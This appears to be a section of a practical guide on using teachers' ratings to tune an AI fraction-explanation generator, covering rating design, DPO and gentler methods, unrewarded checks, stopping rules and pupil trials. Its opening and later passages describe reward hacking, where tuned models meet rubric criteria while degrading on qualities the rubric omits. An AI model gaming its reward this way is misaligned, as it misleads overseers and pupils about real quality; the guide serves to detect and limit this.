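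A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026); no study of teaching material has made the same comparison. The researchers tuned a model on rubric scores from a strong judge, then had three leading AI models compare its answers with the original model's. These judges preferred the tuned model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The researchers argue that this happens because a generator can satisfy the listed criteria while getting worse at things the rubric leaves out, such as precision, relevance and conciseness. No doctors rated the answers, so we don't know which verdict doctors would have agreed with.

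*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training starts. Teachers are well placed to find such faults, but only if they judge the tuned model's explanations without the rubric. The experts who checked EduAlign used its rubric, and the AI judge that checked Edu-QuRating used criteria that overlapped with the training rewards. Both evaluations could have shown a clear improvement even if teachers reading the answers without a rubric would have preferred the original model's. An AI judge that scores one explanation at a time can't penalise repetition across explanations, even if its scores closely match the panel's.

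## How a team can collect ratings, limit tuning and test the result

The fraction product team has 20 hours from each of four teachers and several ways to use their ratings. Some of the easiest safeguards work only if the team sets them up before rating or tuning begins.

### Before anyone rates

The team should first write down its target as a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "a week after reading the explanation, pupils can add two fractions with different denominators without help". It can then ask teachers to predict that result, with a question such as "How likely is a pupil who made this error to get 1/4 + 2/5 right next week?" If they are asked "How good is this explanation?", they may reward polish instead. The case for asking for a prediction rests mostly on reasoning, with some support from the classroom research in which specific items predicted pupils' gains better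 than overall impressions did.

Next, the company has to decide whose standard counts, which it can't settle by experiment. Offering both styles as a setting would halve the pairs for each, so for a first version the company might choose "ask before explaining", tell schools about the choice, and have all four teachers rate against that rule.

The teachers should also see deliberately poor explanations, as Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend. The team could write 20, ten with a wrong sum and ten with a correct sum but no reason why halves and thirds need a common denominator. A teacher who gives a 4 to several of the wrong sums is probably skimming. There is weaker evidence that poor examples improve the other ratings. In the lesson-planning experiment, the share of 4s and 5s fell from 90% to 52% when damaged plans replaced most of the good ones, but ratings of the unchanged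 plans barely moved. The educators started using the bottom of the scale but did not spread out their ratings of good work. The team should exclude the 20 poor explanations from its training pairs and from its agreement figures, which they would inflate.

### Where 2,400 ratings could go

Three of the teachers supply the training data, and the fourth stays out of it so that she can test the result.

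| Use | Who rates | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deliberately poor explanations | All four | 80 |
| 60 shared pairs | All four | 480 |
| 60 of the shared explanations again, a month later | All four | 240 |
| 450 more pairs, one teacher per pair | Three training teachers | 900 |
| 150 pairs from the tuned generator, one teacher per pair | Three training teachers | 300 |
| 200 comparisons between versions of the generator | Fourth teacher | 400 |

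Each teacher gives 600 ratings. By the earlier rule of thumb, the training pairs carry about as much information as 100 correctly rated pairs, which is also what the team would get if all four teachers rated the same 300 pairs. Most pairs get only one teacher's rating, which saves enough time for the checks.

All four start with the shared pairs. If one teacher's ratings have a reliability of about 0.30, the team can estimate it to within roughly 0.14 from 60 pairs, just enough to distinguish 0.30 from 0.15. At 0.15, a pair rated by one teacher carries less than half as much information as it would at 0.30, so the team should fix the rating form before collecting the other ratings. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by AI models, uses a pilot of 30 drawings to set the number of raters. Its figures imply that the best estimate of reliability called for seven raters per drawing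 and the cautious estimate for 12, so a small pilot can leave a lot of uncertainty.

Experiments give some support for spreading out the remaining ratings, though none of those below trained a generator. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), researchers predicted how panels would label emotions in conversations. Spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 settings, significantly so in 14. Extra labels on the same item helped less and less. On one data set, the first extra label cut the prediction error by 0.58 units and the second by 0.22.

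In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about comparing models. They found that reliable comparisons usually took more than ten ratings per item, although about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough. Extra ratings per item helped most with measures that depend on the full spread of opinion. The fraction team mainly wants to know which explanation is better on average, so it gains more from rating more pairs than from collecting more ratings per pair. The shared pairs are an exception, because there the team wants to see the spread of opinion.

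Based on a study of professional translators, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* strongly recommends that the same person rate every version of one input, and it advises dividing the work equally among raters. For the fraction product, one teacher therefore rates both explanations in a pair, and each training teacher rates 150 of the 450 pairs.

### Which errors and which pairs

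The 510 pairs in the first training round could come from 510 different errors, or from fewer errors with several explanations each. The evidence on which is better conflicts. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) applied DPO to a small model that had already learned to write sonnets by imitation. The model's text-overlap score of about 41 rose by 0.28 points with 65 pairs from new prompts, but didn't rise with 325 pairs from only 65 prompts. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling family of models, also concludes that more pairs from repeated prompts don't necessarily improve DPO.

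*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) reports that, for the same amount of annotation, ranking more responses per prompt raised reward scores more than adding prompts did. But pupils' errors can be collected without a teacher reading them first, so adding prompts with different errors is probably the safer choice.

The team can also choose which pairs to have rated. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that it was better to collect more of the ratings in early rounds, and to choose pairs that the reward model scored almost equally. The first finding fits a plan with 510 pairs before tuning and 150 after. The second may not carry over to teachers, because the study used a model in place of human annotators, and people make most of their mistakes on close pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) argues that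 choosing informative pairs matters most when few pairs can be compared (175 in its case).

### Trying gentler methods before DPO

The team can use the same ratings in several ways, some of which push much harder on the score than others.

| Method | How the team uses the ratings | How hard it pushes on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Revised prompt | Reads the reasons for low ratings, rewrites the generator's instructions and compares two or three versions | Very little, because there are few versions to choose from |
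| Filtering | Rejects the lowest-scoring fifth of drafts | KL divergence of 0.22 |
| Best-of-4 | Shows pupils the highest-scoring of four drafts | KL divergence of at most 0.64 |
| Best-of-16 | Shows pupils the highest-scoring of 16 drafts | KL divergence of at most 1.84 |
| DPO | Changes the generator's weights | No fixed limit; it depends on the penalty and the number of training steps |

Revising a prompt needs the least data. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) optimised prompts automatically with at most 200 training and 300 validation examples, and one of its methods used no more than 15 examples in each of eight passes. Revising a prompt by hand is also the only method in the table that directly uses teachers' written reasons, which helped Oak improve its judge.

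Automatic prompt revision can apply much stronger optimisation pressure. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) used a language model to propose edits to an AI tutor's prompt, and kept or reversed each edit according to a rubric score from a single trial. With only one trial, a lucky score can preserve a useless edit, and over many edits the process selects for whatever the rubric rewards. The fraction team can avoid most of this risk by comparing three hand-written prompts on 50 errors each.

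Filtering and best-of-n need a score for every new draft, so they depend on a reward model or an AI judge. Filtering can work with a less accurate score, because recognising a bad explanation is easier than choosing the best of several good ones. A program can reject wrong sums without any ratings. Best-of-4 needs four times as much computation for every explanation a pupil sees, which is the main practical reason to switch to DPO.

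No study seems to compare all these methods on the same small set of expert ratings. The recommendation to try them in this order rests on reasoning and the general experiments on overoptimisation. The sonnet study suggests that DPO on a hundred pairs may add very little to imitation, but its model was small and its score was not based on anyone's rating of the sonnets' quality.

The team should compare the result of any method it tries with the original generator running on the best revised prompt. Otherwise it might credit DPO with an improvement that adding two sentences to the prompt would have achieved.

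### Measures that tuning doesn't reward

Before tuning, the team has the original generator write 2,000 explanations and measures several properties that are not part of the reward. It repeats the measurements during tuning. Programs can do nearly all of this, so the large sample takes no teacher time. The limits below are invented, and each team would have to choose its own.

| Property | Measure | Reason to pause |
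|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of explanations with a wrong sum | Rises from 2% to over 3% |
| Length | Average number of words | Rises by more than 20% |
| Repetition | Share of one pupil's explanations that use the same picture or example | Rises by half |
| Variety | Average similarity between explanations of different errors | Rises by more than 10% |
| Fit to the pupil | Share of explanations that mention the pupil's own answer | Falls by more than 5 points |

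The lesson-planning experiment provides the clearest evidence for such checks. Its tuning index rose while a separate measure of repetition went from about 0.49 to its maximum of 1. In Woodrow and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's pieces of feedback were the most similar to one another, the assistants' the least, and the tuned model's in between, although the differences weren't statistically significant. Evaluators who preferred GPT-4o's feedback sometimes called the tuned model's too wordy, which is a reason to monitor length.

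The team should hesitate to build these measures into the reward, because they would then stop being independent checks, and building them in may not help. During the development of the Ling models, ordinary DPO did better than a version that controls length, particularly on mathematics and coding.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz also propose changing one fact about the learner and checking whether the teaching changes. The fraction team could write 50 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair would describe the same error, but one pupil has never seen unlike denominators and the other learned the method last month. If the original generator adjusts its explanation in 35 of the pairs and the tuned one in 10, tuning has made the generator less responsive to pupils, even if its score has risen.

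Someone should also read the 20 highest-scoring of the 2,000 explanations. If 10% of all explanations open with praise, about two of the top 20 should do so by chance. If 15 of the 20 do, the reward model is probably scoring praise too highly. Reading them takes about 40 minutes and can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure.

### Fresh ratings and a rule for stopping

A month after the first ratings, the three teachers whose ratings are used for training rate 150 pairs from the tuned generator, mixed with 60 explanations they have rated before. Comparing the old and new ratings of those 60 shows how consistently each teacher rates and whether she has become stricter.

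The new pairs show whether the reward model still works on the text the generator now writes. If a single teacher's reliability is 0.30, even a perfect reward model would agree with her on only 68% of pairs. With 150 pairs, the measured agreement has a standard error of about four points. If agreement has fallen to around 50%, the reward model is little better than chance, and the team should retrain it before tuning further.

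The team needs to write its stopping rule before it sees the results. A team with good numbers may be tempted to dismiss a tester's doubts, as OpenAI did before releasing the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. The rule could rely on the fourth teacher's judgments of explanations for 200 errors kept out of training. For each error, she rates both explanations and picks the better one, so there are no ties.

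Halfway through tuning, she compares the tuned generator with the original on 50 of these errors. The team continues only if she prefers the tuned version at least 30 times and no unrewarded measure has crossed its limit. If the two versions were equally good, the tuned one would reach 30 wins about 10% of the time. If she would prefer it for 70% of errors in the long run, it would do so about 95% of the time. At the end, she compares the final version with the halfway version on 50 other errors, and the team keeps the halfway version unless the final one wins at least 30 times.

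Both decisions favour less tuning when the evidence is weak. Experiments with language models support stopping early in general, but the threshold of 30 comes only from this calculation.

The fourth teacher's last 100 comparisons are between the chosen version and the original generator with its revised prompt. These comparisons should use the remaining 100 errors, because a version may have won an earlier comparison partly by luck.

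A panel can be much better at comparing versions than at ranking single outputs. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* reports that translators agreed only weakly when they ranked systems on single English-Chinese documents, with an average rank correlation of 0.29. When two translators' rankings were based on all the documents both had rated, the correlation was 0.85.

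### Asking teachers outside the panel

The fourth teacher's 200 comparisons give a lot of information about her preferences but little about other teachers'. Treating them as 200 independent opinions would overstate the evidence. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between models using real ratings of online comments. When they accounted for the same people having rated whole batches of comments, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

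A company that sells to many schools should therefore recruit outside teachers for the final comparison. *Sherpa* (2026), for example, recruited 96 high-school teachers online to compare replies from a tuned AI tutor and the untuned one in 320 tutoring situations, with three judgements of each. The tuned tutor won 79.6% of the judgements that weren't ties.

Half the situations involved kinds of student request absent from the training data, and the published counts imply a 78% win rate on those. This is a stronger test than Garrod and colleagues used, because their held-out tasks resembled their training tasks. For the fraction product, 30 teachers could each compare ten pairs in about 40 minutes, and some pairs could involve subtraction, which the panel never rated.

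### Testing on pupils

Outside teachers can still share the panel's mistaken ideas about what helps pupils, so the target itself calls for a test on pupils. The usual design assigns pupils at random to the old or the new version and gives them all the same test later. To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations with 80% power (an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real), each group needs about

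$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

pupils.

| Design | Pupils per group for 0.2 SD | Pupils per group for 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of individual pupils | 390 | 1,570 |
| The same, with an earlier test that explains half the variation in scores | 200 | 785 |
| Random assignment of whole classes of 25, with no earlier test | 1,800 | 7,200 |

The last row assumes that 15% of the variation in scores lies between classes. Because pupils in the same class then have more similar scores, the required number of pupils grows by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6. A product that shows each pupil a separate screen can avoid this increase by assigning pupils individually, as Eedi Labs planned to do in its 2026 trial. The plan was to have 375 pupils in each of the two AI groups. Even with an earlier test, the trial would have a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference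 of 0.1 standard deviations between those groups, and a 99.2% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2.

Better explanations might well have a smaller effect than that. The gain of 0.42 from best-of-16 in the earlier example was measured in standard deviations between explanations. If the spread between explanations is only a tenth of the spread between pupils, the gain in test scores is 0.042 standard deviations, and the trial needs about 8,900 pupils per group. Many explanations over a term could add up to a larger effect, but nobody has measured how much larger.

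A small team usually has access to only a few classes. With 100 pupils split into two groups, a trial has 80% power only for differences of at least 0.56 standard deviations, which is more than a change in wording is likely to achieve. The trial would therefore probably find no significant difference even if the new version was better. Small teams use teachers' ratings instead because they produce a clear result within weeks, although they measure teachers' opinions of the material rather than its effect on pupils.

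### Randomising explanations instead of pupils

In a less demanding design, the product chooses between the old and new generators each time a pupil makes an error, then records whether the pupil gets the next question of that type right. Each pupil sees explanations from both generators, so differences in ability largely cancel out. To detect a rise in the success rate from 60.7% to 66.2% with 80% power, the team needs about 1,200 explanations from each generator. With 100 pupils, that is 24 explanations per pupil, which a product could collect in a term. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would take only about seven per pupil.

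This design can show which explanations lead to more correct answers soon afterwards. It can't easily show lasting learning, because a pupil who understands common denominators after one explanation from the new generator will do better on later questions whichever generator explains the next error. This makes the two generators look more alike than they are. Explanations that give the answer away can also improve the immediate result, so the next question should use different numbers and pupils should answer it without help.

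The team can reduce both problems by randomly assigning each pupil's topics to the old or new generator. One pupil might get the new generator's explanations of errors in adding fractions and the old one's explanations of errors in comparing them, while another gets the reverse. The team can then compare the generators on each topic with a quiz some weeks later. Eedi Labs' trial assigns pupils rather than topics to conditions, but its registration lists a similar range of outcomes, including a follow-up question on the same idea, the next question in the quiz, and interim quizzes on the previous four weeks' work. If pupils see explanations from both generators throughout the term, though, randomising topics won't show how getting every explanation from the new one would affect their motivation or attention.

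Randomising explanations also lets the team test whether the panel's ratings predict learning. It can take pairs in which all four teachers preferred the same explanation, remove any pairs with mistakes, and show each pupil one of the two explanations at random. If pupils do better after the teachers' favourites, the ratings predict something about learning, and the size of the difference shows how much. About 1,200 pupils' answers for each group would be enough to detect a difference of five or six percentage points. A smaller test that finds no difference could have missed one of that size.
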